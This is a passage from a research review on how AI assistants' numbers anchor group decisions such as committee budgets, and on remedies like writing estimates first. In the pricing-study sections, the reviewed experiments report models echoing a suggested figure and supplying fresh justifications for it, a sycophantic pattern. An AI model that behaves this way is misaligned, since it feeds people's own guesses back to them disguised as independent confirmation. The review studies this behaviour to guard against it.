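| Fourth: advice on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth: advice on request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth: advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
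| Fifth: advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so besides filling gaps in their knowledge, the AI must have led some of them to give up answers that would have been correct. In the fifth experiment, without payment, the share of wrong answers rose from about 38% to 92%. Average confidence also rose in the third experiment, the only one that measured it, from 30 to 76 out of 100 without payment and from 38 to 74 with payment.

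Having money at stake made people more careful about using the AI, but not careful enough. In the third experiment, people who could earn or lose money consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for people who couldn't. In the fifth, the payment rule implies that people who saw the AI's answers lost an average of about 39 cents over the six questions, while people who didn't see them lost about 4 cents.

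Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the AI's advice was usually wrong. But participants had no obvious way of knowing that, and following an AI that usually knows about films would have been reasonable. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. So the experiments show what happens when an AI that people trust is wrong, but not that people generally trust AI too much. Whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right remains untested.

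In a committee, one member admitting they don't know may be enough to prompt a check. If five members each decided independently whether to answer, and declined at the rates from the fifth experiment without payment, the chance that at least one would decline is 88% without the AI and 5% with it. At the rates with payment, it is 92% and 30%. Real members influence one another, and a project's cost is very different from a film detail, so these figures only roughly illustrate how an AI could remove the doubt that prompts a check.

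### A second AI may add little

Group members who doubt a figure may ask another AI. The three models Spiro tested on forecasts made strongly correlated errors, so agreement between AIs can be weak evidence. People may still find such agreement convincing.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AIs. In the main experiment, 260 participants each made 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three topics: whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want to see a speed-dating partner again. For each prediction, they gave a first answer, read each AI's prediction and reasons, and then gave a final answer. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words.

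Three AIs helped more than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for dating. The number of AIs made no reliable difference for reoffending, and five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task. If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the models had learned from the same 500 cases, so each extra AI probably added less new information than an independent one would have.

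Agreement among the AIs strongly affected whether people kept their first answer. The table covers only panels of three, in cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to the majority: AIs unanimous | Switched: one AI dissented | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: AIs unanimous | Kept it: one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
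| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

When one AI dissented, people gave up their own answer about half as often. This protected them when the majority was wrong, but it also made them less willing to follow a correct majority. On the income task, they accepted a correct majority's answer 90% of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 46% when one dissented. When people initially disagreed with the majority, their final answers were slightly less accurate with a dissenting AI than without one on all three tasks.

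Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the effect of agreement partly to pressure to conform. Some participants described such pressure, but it is also sensible to be more cautious when the panel is split, because two votes against one are weaker evidence than three against none. Whether the AIs agreed also depended on the case rather than on random assignment, and the cases on which they all agreed may have been easier.

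When one of five AIs gave a different answer from the other four, people switched their answers less often on reoffending and dating, but not reliably on income. When the AIs split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones, so asking more AIs until one disagrees is not a dependable way to improve a decision. Three AI estimates of about 100 thousand might still end a committee's discussion, while one estimate of 150 thousand might reopen it. This is a guess, since the participants worked alone and none of the advice was numerical.

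### The AI may repeat the group's own number

Groups often mention numbers before they consult an AI. A member may include one in the question, as in "We're thinking about a hundred thousand, does that sound right?" An assistant that works from a meeting's live captions, as Google's does, can receive members' guesses even if the question contains none. Language models can be anchored too, so the AI's answer may partly reflect the group's own guess.

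In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Lou and Sun found that older models' predictions shifted with numbers mentioned in the prompt. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to predict quantities such as the temperature in Ottawa the following Sunday. The prompt might mention that Tom had predicted 60°F or that Sally had predicted 76°F. In all but 11 of 162 comparisons, the higher hint led to the higher answer. Telling the models to reason step by step or to ignore the hint was not enough to prevent this. Some hints were useful evidence, such as a share's highest price the week before, so part of the shift was reasonable.

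Newer models can resist an anchor when they know the answer. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gave models a number one and a half times too high or too low, then asked them factual questions. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly moved toward numbers that the prompt described as random. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew so many of the answers in a preliminary check that Jhang excluded them from the formal anchoring tests. Resisting an anchor on questions a model can already answer doesn't show that it would resist a suggested cost for an unfamiliar project.

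*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model, had a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions but between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities. When it had no relevant knowledge, the model essentially returned the anchor. The cost of a committee's project falls between these extremes, because an AI can't look up the final figure but may know what similar projects cost. Even accurate models can be susceptible to anchors when their confidence is low, according to earlier work by Owusu and Feldman described in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026).

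Longer reasoning doesn't seem to stop AI models from anchoring. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, management decisions with and without an anchor. All seven moved toward the anchor, by an average of about 16% of the answer scale, and those that reasoned for longer did not reliably move less. The anchoring test used only five decisions, and GPT-5.1 reasoned for about the same length whatever limit the researcher set.

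The evidence closest to a committee's cost estimate comes from Cohen and Hage-Youssef's *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, which collected more than 350,000 price recommendations for a new T-shirt from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The models received a detailed brief, including production costs and competitors' prices. Some prompts added that an intern, a colleague, a manager, a consulting firm or another AI had suggested a particular price. In other conversations, the model first gave its own price, and the researchers then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and mentioned the suggested price.

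The table shows average results across the sources for suggestions about 20% below and above each model's usual price. The anchoring index is calculated from the average recommendations.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average price with no suggestion | $63.71 | $56.97 |
| Suggested prices | $52 and $78 | $47 and $70 |
| Average price after the low suggestion | $58.33 | $52.46 |
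| Average price after the high suggestion | $70.12 | $68.39 |
| Anchoring index | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Adopted the low price exactly after one challenge | 99.6% | 25.9% |
| Adopted the high price exactly after one challenge | 97.5% | 32.1% |

These indices are as large as many measured in people. Absurd numbers had little effect on the models. A suggestion of $1,000 raised the average price by only about $0.50 for Claude and $5.50 for GPT-5.4 Mini. An AI may therefore catch a colleague's typing error but accept a plausible guess that is wrong.

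Suggestions from another AI also moved both models. When the high price supposedly came from an AI, Claude raised its recommendation by $4.58 and GPT-5.4 Mini by $11.41. A committee is therefore likely to get a more independent answer by asking a second AI the original question than by asking it to review the first AI's figure.

Challenging Claude after it answered had a much larger effect than giving it the suggested price beforehand. In one conversation, it first recommended $48 for a shirt. After being told that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to that price on the grounds that the shirt was a luxury item. Claude adopted the $160 price in 13% of conversations after one challenge and 83% after up to five, while GPT-5.4 Mini never did. Every challenge included a suggested price, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of asking only "Are you sure?"

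Other tests suggest that the effect depends on the model and on how the number reaches it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often shift toward a claim in the prompt whether or not the user believes it. Group members may therefore influence an assistant even by mentioning a number they don't endorse. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), some of the models that were best at probability problems became highly vulnerable when a user's wrong answer came with a misleading justification written by an AI. By contrast, *The Price of Agreement* (2026) found only low to modest drops in performance on financial tasks when users disputed a correct answer, although another version of the test caused significant drops.

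Together, these results suggest that a group can get its own guess back from an assistant and mistake it for outside confirmation. Suppose a member of the budget committee says "maybe 100 thousand", and the assistant would have estimated 140 thousand on its own. If the assistant gives the guess a weight of 0.45, about what Claude gave suggested prices, it answers 122 thousand. The two figures are now 22 thousand apart instead of 40 thousand, so the guess looks better supported than it is. If the committee splits the difference, it budgets 111 thousand. The guess then has a total weight of 72.5%, with 50 percentage points coming directly from the member and 22.5 through the assistant.

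The committee may not notice this double counting, because the assistant can supply new reasons for a number it took from the conversation.

Nobody seems to have observed a live group mistaking an AI's repetition of a member's figure for independent support. Cohen and Hage-Youssef warn that managers may mistake an AI's answer for an independent second opinion, but their experiment had no human participants. Parisi and colleagues' facilitators repeated members' proposals to real groups, but the effect was unclear. Chiang and colleagues' groups used predictions as tiebreakers, but those predictions did not depend on what members had said.

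The evidence for the AI's part of the loop is better, but it comes mainly from older or smaller models than the best now available. Jhang tested newer models, but on questions with known answers and with numbers described as random or as coming from a reliable source. It is still unclear how far today's strongest models would move toward a colleague's guess about an uncertain cost.

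## Which designs keep a group from settling on an unchecked number?

The most useful remedy is probably for every member to write down an estimate before anyone asks the AI. Experiments have had mixed results on whether this makes people harder to sway, but it gives the group independent numbers it can still use after the AI answers. Other remedies change how the figure looks, or get a person or an AI to argue against it. Nobody seems to have tried any of these remedies in a live group that heard a cost estimate or forecast from an AI. The evidence comes from people working alone, from groups without an AI, and from groups that received an AI's yes-or-no prediction.

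The table lists the remedies in the order in which they would act in a meeting.

| When it acts | Remedy | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before the figure | Each member records an estimate | Tested with individuals (with AI) |
| Before the figure | Members reveal sealed estimates together | Tested in human groups only |
| Before the figure | The group goes through the facts | Tested with individuals (no AI) |
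| In the figure | A range instead of one number | Untested |
| In the figure | Visible inputs and arithmetic | Tested with individuals (with AI) |
| In the figure | An "unchecked" label | Untested, apart from similar labels with individuals |
| In the figure | A second, conflicting number | Tested with individuals (with and without AI) |
| After the figure | Members think of reasons why it may be wrong | Tested with individuals (no AI) |
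| After the figure | An AI argues against the emerging choice | Tested with AI in live groups |

### Estimating before the AI answers

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of holding back an AI's answer. Their 199 participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and chose a substitute for it. The researchers set a simulated AI to make suggestions and to pick the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In some conditions, participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. In others, they had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

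The table shows how well people picked out the ingredient. It combines the three held-back designs, which did not differ reliably from one another. The last row is a rough calculation from the other results.

| | No AI | Answer shown at once | Answer held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
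| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Holding back the AI's answer reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. They also seem to have benefited less from its correct answers, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A 30-second wait worked about as well as having people decide before seeing the answer, so some of the benefit may come from having time to think.

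Participants who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. A committee that chooses its procedure by asking members which they prefer may therefore choose badly.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-ray images of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each image showed. An AI gave its confidence in every finding and red-flagged those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the output and could then revise it.

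When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided before seeing the flag. That difference is weak evidence by itself (p = 0.07), but findings near the 60% threshold for flagging give a clearer result. A finding rated at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one rated at 59%, so a sudden jump in diagnoses at the threshold must come mostly from the flag. The jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the flag from the start and 11 points for those who decided first.

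Deciding first took no extra time; both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who decided first hardly used the AI afterward. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the AI's. This probably made them less accurate, because the AI was right on 94% of findings, compared with 90% for the radiologists who decided first and 91% for the others. On findings where radiologists usually agree, those who decided first were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%).

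Those who had decided first were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A committee member who has written down 140 thousand might similarly start defending that number.

The earlier experiment with risk scores by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton had the opposite result: people who answered first ended up closer to the AI. The radiologists were experts and may have trusted their first answers more than the lay people did. Revising a 33-part diagnosis is also more work than changing one percentage. Neither study involved a group, so it is hard to predict whether writing down their own numbers first would make committee members follow an AI more or less.

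The case for having members write down their estimates before they see the AI's number doesn't depend on what that number is. Suppose the five members of a budget committee write down 90, 120, 140, 160 and 190 thousand, and the assistant then gives a figure of 100 thousand. The committee can average all six numbers to get 133 thousand. This gives the AI a weight of 1/6, which is appropriate if it is about as accurate as a member. If everyone instead moves halfway to the assistant's figure during the discussion, the members' average falls from 140 to 120 thousand, but the original numbers are still on paper. The members can see the shift and ask what they learned that justifies it.

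### Sealed estimates and background facts

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts send written estimates and reasons to a coordinator without meeting one another. The coordinator returns an anonymous summary, usually with the middle estimate, the spread and the main arguments. The experts then revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing much. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted five studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups, one in which they were less accurate, and two ties.

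Planning poker is a faster version for people in the same meeting. Software teams use it to estimate how much work a task will take. Each member lays a card with their estimate face down, and everyone turns their cards over together. The members with the highest and lowest numbers explain their reasoning, and then the team plays another round. The sessions with three developers and two AI agents worked in much the same way, but nobody has tested whether the routine limits an AI's influence.

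Turning the cards over together removes the advantage that the first speaker has in Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model, because all five numbers are visible before anyone can react to one of them. An AI's figure can be a sixth card, as long as nobody sees it before the cards are turned over. The person who explains their number first might still have extra influence in the next round.

The usual rule, that the members with the highest and lowest estimates explain them, would not be enough when committee members know about different missing costs. In the example with three unlisted costs, the sealed estimates would be 100, 100, 115, 120 and 125 thousand. Only the member with 125 thousand and one of those with 100 thousand would have to explain. The committee would hear about the permit, but might never hear about the installation or the training, which together cost 35 thousand. It would do better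 to ask every member which costs they included that are missing from the papers.

Reviewing the facts before hearing the figure may also help. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, asked 289 people eight questions, such as the length of the Mississippi. Before estimating, some saw an anchor and then background information, while others saw them in the reverse order.

The researchers divided the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, which differs from the usual anchoring index. A score of 0 means that the person repeated the anchor and 1 means that the person gave the right answer, so a lower score suggests stronger anchoring. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when the facts came first. The scores also depend on what people know, because someone who saw no anchor would score 1 only by knowing the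 answer.

The published statistics are also inconsistent. Wu and colleagues report an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, but their averages and standard deviations imply about 0.79. The reported effect is within the range of 0.35 to 0.55 that they predicted from their theory, but the recalculated one is above it. The order of the facts and the anchor may still matter, but other researchers need to confirm this. A committee can act on the result anyway with little risk, since its members have to go through the papers at some point.

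An AI could help at this stage without giving a number. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a design in which a person spends about seven minutes with a chatbot that asks about their views on a policy. The chatbot has instructions to look for important points the person hasn't explored and to show no preference of its own. A similar chatbot might remind a committee member of the permit before the meeting, but opinions about policies are quite different from cost estimates.

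### Changing how the figure looks

If an assistant answers "70 to 130 thousand" instead of "100 thousand", the committee can tell roughly how much weight to give the figure. If such ranges contain the true cost 90% of the time and the errors follow a bell curve, the assistant typically misses by about 18 thousand. If each of five members typically misses by 20 thousand, the best weight for the middle of the assistant's range is about 0.19. For a range of 50 to 150 thousand, the best weight falls to about 0.08.

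Asking the assistant for a range instead of a single figure helps only if the range is about as wide as the real uncertainty. A committee can test this on finished projects by counting how often the actual cost falls inside the assistant's range. Ranges that are too narrow make the estimate look more reliable than it is. Even a good range stops helping if somebody records it in the minutes as "about 100". No experiment seems to have compared ranges with single figures from an AI in a live group.

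Showing the inputs and arithmetic has better support, from the studies of individuals that Fok and Weld reviewed. For a cost estimate, the assistant should list the items, their prices, the source of each price and, most important for the three unlisted costs, what the total leaves out.

A label such as "unchecked" is easy to add, but research on similar labels suggests that it may have little effect. In *Overcoming Anchoring Bias*, Haag, Stingl and colleagues (2023) tested whether an AI's assessment can protect people from an anchor set by someone else. In their first experiment, 260 people in Germany estimated the market price of six used cars from real online listings that showed the seller's asking price. Some participants saw a traffic light, which was green if the asking price was within 10% of an AI's prediction, yellow if it was within 20%, and red if it was further off. Some also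 saw a chart of how features such as the car's age contributed to the prediction.

The table shows how the AI's help changed the distance between people's estimates and the asking price, compared with no help. The figures are sums of coefficients from the researchers' statistical model.

| Light | Traffic light only | Traffic light and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Green | €1,917 closer | €2,659 closer |
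| Yellow | €1,510 closer | €1,467 closer |
| Red | €459 further away | €114 further away |

In an experiment by Haag and colleagues, approval from the AI brought people much closer to the asking price, but a warning left them about where they would have been without help. The explanation without a traffic light had no reliable effect on anchoring, and none of the three kinds of help significantly improved accuracy. Haag and colleagues conclude that the AI reduces anchoring on unfair prices, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

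If an "unchecked" label works like the red light, it will do little to move a committee away from a bad figure. It could even cause harm if the assistant puts it on only some of its figures, because members may assume that somebody has checked the rest. The radiologists' results also suggest that labels can have a strong effect when they endorse something. Even though the radiologists could see the AI's exact confidence, a red flag at an arbitrary threshold made them much more likely to report a finding.

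Labels that express doubt have had mixed results. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a note about the AI's confidence, added when the AI was unsure, made no reliable difference. In Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, a confidence label seemed to help more than extra time did. A label may work better if it tells members what to check, as "Nobody has checked the installation cost" does. The word "unchecked" alone could apply to almost any number in a meeting.

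### Would a second number help?

A second number usually weakens the first one's influence, and it may do so more after a pause. In *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors*, the first anchor had more influence than the second whether or not the anchors were plausible, but this effect was not reliable when people did a distracting task after each anchor. A committee that has heard its assistant's figure might therefore benefit from discussing another agenda item before it looks at a supplier's quote. This is speculative, since the participants worked alone and the distraction may have weakened their memory of both numbers.

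*How Multiple Anchors Affect Judgment* reports evidence that an extreme figure is easier to counter than a plausible one. The evidence comes from three experiments and from eBay auctions in the United States and China, where people were spending their own money. In the experiments, people saw both anchors at once. A committee could do the same by putting the assistant's figure next to the cost of its own last similar project.

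Haag and colleagues also tested an irrelevant anchor by placing an advertisement for a €60,000 garage below the car listings. The advertisement raised the average estimate from €9,419 to €10,419 when the listings had no asking price, but had no effect when they showed one. A relevant number can apparently cancel the effect of an irrelevant one, but this is little evidence of what happens when two relevant numbers conflict.

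A second number that also comes from an AI may weaken the first AI's influence without leading members to give their own judgment more weight. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, two AIs shown together had a combined weight of 0.65, the same as the city's AI had alone. People split that weight between the two AIs and kept the same weight on their own forecasts.

Averaging figures from two AIs may also add little accuracy. Suppose each AI typically misses by 20 thousand, and their errors have a correlation of 0.77, like those of the models Spiro tested. Their average will typically miss by 18.8 thousand, compared with 14.1 thousand if their errors were independent. Asking the same AI several times isn't dependable either, because Jhang found that doing so does not uniformly reduce a model's biases.

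A conflicting figure may help members keep their own views, as a dissenting AI did in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. A number from a different kind of source, such as an invoice or a quote, is probably more useful than another AI's estimate because it is less likely to contain the same error.

### Arguing against the figure

Once a group has heard a number, the simplest remedy is to consider the opposite. Before people settle on an estimate, somebody asks them why the number might be wrong. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer reported that experts moved less toward a suggested value after listing arguments against it. Chapman and Johnson similarly found that anchoring weakened when people thought of differences between the anchor and the item. These experiments tested individuals and did not involve an AI.

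For the budget committee, the question "Why might 100 thousand be too low?" gives the three members with unlisted costs an obvious chance to mention them. But asking only that question tends to raise the budget even when the figure is right, so the committee should also ask why it might be too high. Either question helps only if the members have some relevant knowledge. If nobody has run such a project before, they may produce weak arguments or none.

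An AI can also prompt this kind of reflection. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared three roles for an AI helping individuals: recommending an answer, offering analysis without a direct recommendation, and opposing the person's choice as a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate consistently reduced over-reliance but made people reject more good advice. When the AI was not very accurate, the analyst reduced both over-reliance and the rejection of good advice.

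*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a devil's advocate in live group discussions. The 350 participants, in 120 groups of two or three, predicted whether real defendants would reoffend. For each defendant, members first made their own predictions, then saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case in a text chat, and voted. In most groups, a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, joined the chat and challenged either the AI's prediction or most members' initial view. Some versions posted three critical questions at the start, and others replied to members throughout the discussion.

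Of these four designs, only the chatbot that kept challenging the AI's prediction significantly improved accuracy compared with having no devil's advocate (p = 0.047). The improvement was probably no more than about 7 percentage points, and one p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence when researchers have tested four designs. None of the designs significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong.

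The researchers had deliberately trained the AI on data that left out most black defendants with few earlier offences. It was right on only 37.5% of such cases in the experiment, compared with 62.5% of the others. A devil's advocate would have been most valuable on those cases, but the improvement came mainly on the others. The chatbot had the AI's predictions but no information about what was wrong with its training data. An assistant's critic would have the same problem if it had only the committee's papers, because they don't mention the missing permit.

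Groups with a devil's advocate chatbot that kept challenging the AI were the most accurate and wrote longer discussions, but their members rated their own performance lower than members in any other condition did. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. Some groups got tired of the chatbot's repetition, and one member wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own."

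A chatbot that disagrees with a group can also make the group's junior members feel better or worse. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 24 groups of four people in South Korea. Three members of each group were "seniors" told to be cautious, and the fourth was a "junior" told to be bold. The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. The groups chose a person to promote and a contractor to hire, once with an AI in the chat and once without.

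In some groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments. In others, the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted without naming the junior. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI made its own arguments | AI also relayed the junior's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
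| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

About 80% of the decisions still followed the seniors' preference. Several seniors said they gave the AI's arguments less weight because an AI had made them. The juniors had to watch the others ignore the views it relayed for them, and found it tiring to follow the discussion while writing to the AI. If a junior member of the budget committee knows about the permit, having an assistant mention it anonymously may be worse than showing the group a document.

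*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) also studied an AI devil's advocate in groups with a junior member. One junior member felt less alone because the AI disagreed too. Another thought an AI wasn't worth the energy if the outcome stayed the same.

Groups can also dismiss an AI's criticism of how they run a meeting. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a virtual co-host meant to make video meetings more inclusive. The study had 68 participants in 12 groups, seven of which had the co-host. Participants preferred an AI that asked before it stepped in to one that acted on its own, but hosts and people who talked too much found reasons to disregard its feedback. An assistant that asks "Has everyone written down an estimate?" before it answers a cost question might meet less resistance, because it isn't criticising anyone. The question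 would also remind the group to follow the estimate-first procedure.

Newer systems may do better. Córdova and colleagues' GPT-5 facilitator improved decisions, but arguing against an early consensus was only one of its tasks, so we can't tell from their experiment whether that part helped. Groups can also use process accountability instead of an AI critic, which reduced anchoring in de Wilde and colleagues' human groups.

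### What do the remedies cost?

Most of the remedies take little time. Writing down an estimate might take two minutes, and the radiologists who decided first were no slower overall. A full Delphi process can take days or weeks, which makes sense for a large investment but not for a routine budget. Checking the items behind a total could take a few minutes, or several days if the committee has to wait for quotes. The committee can save time by checking the largest and least certain items first.

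The bigger risk is that a committee will discard good advice. Suppose the remedies lead each of five members to cut the weight they give the AI's figure from 0.5 to 0.25, and that members' estimates are typically off by $20,000. The table shows the group's expected squared error, in thousands of dollars squared.

| The AI's typical error | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 thousand | 26 | 47 |
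| 10 thousand | 45 | 51 |
| 20 thousand | 120 | 70 |
| 30 thousand | 245 | 101 |

The lower weight is better if the AI typically misses by more than about 11.5 thousand. If the AI is more accurate than that, the lower weight does harm, but the harm is small compared with what it prevents when the AI is poor. This favours some resistance to the AI's figures when nobody knows how accurate they are. Once the committee has compared those figures with the actual costs of several projects, it should use that record instead.

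Designs that help members check a figure are less likely to make them distrust a good one than designs that only raise doubt. If a committee finds that an AI assistant's cost estimate left out a permit, it can add 25 thousand for the permit and keep the rest of the estimate. A warning label or a chatbot that always disagrees lowers confidence in good and bad figures alike.

### A short procedure for the budget committee

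The procedure below uses the remedies that seem worth their cost. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. The committee goes through the papers before anyone mentions a total. Each member then writes down an estimate and any cost that the papers leave out. (Tested with individuals. The results disagree on whether writing an estimate first makes people follow an AI less.)

2. One member, who has already written an estimate, asks the assistant in a separate chat that contains none of the group's numbers. The question asks for a range, the items behind it, and what it leaves out. (Tests on AI models support keeping the group's numbers out. Tests with individuals support answers that people can verify. The range is untested.)

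3. Everyone reveals their estimates at the same time, with the assistant's figure as a sixth card. (Tested in human groups only, without the AI's card.)

4. Each member names the costs that their own estimate includes and the papers don't. The committee adds any that are missing from the assistant's list. (Untested for costs. Live groups with an AI facilitator have shared more facts when it asked for them, but this did not always improve their decisions.)

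5. The chair asks why the assistant's figure might be too low and why it might be too high. Someone checks the largest items against an invoice or a quote, and the minutes say which items nobody has checked. (Considering the opposite: tested with individuals. The note in the minutes: untested.)

6. Members write down a second estimate, and the committee compares the new average with the average of the six cards. If the two differ a lot, somebody has to name the fact that explains the difference. (Untested, though accountability for the process has reduced anchoring in human groups.)

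7. When the project is finished, the committee records the actual cost next to the first estimates, the assistant's figure and the budget. After several projects, it can work out how much weight the assistant deserves. (Untested in groups. The calculation assumes that future projects resemble past ones.)
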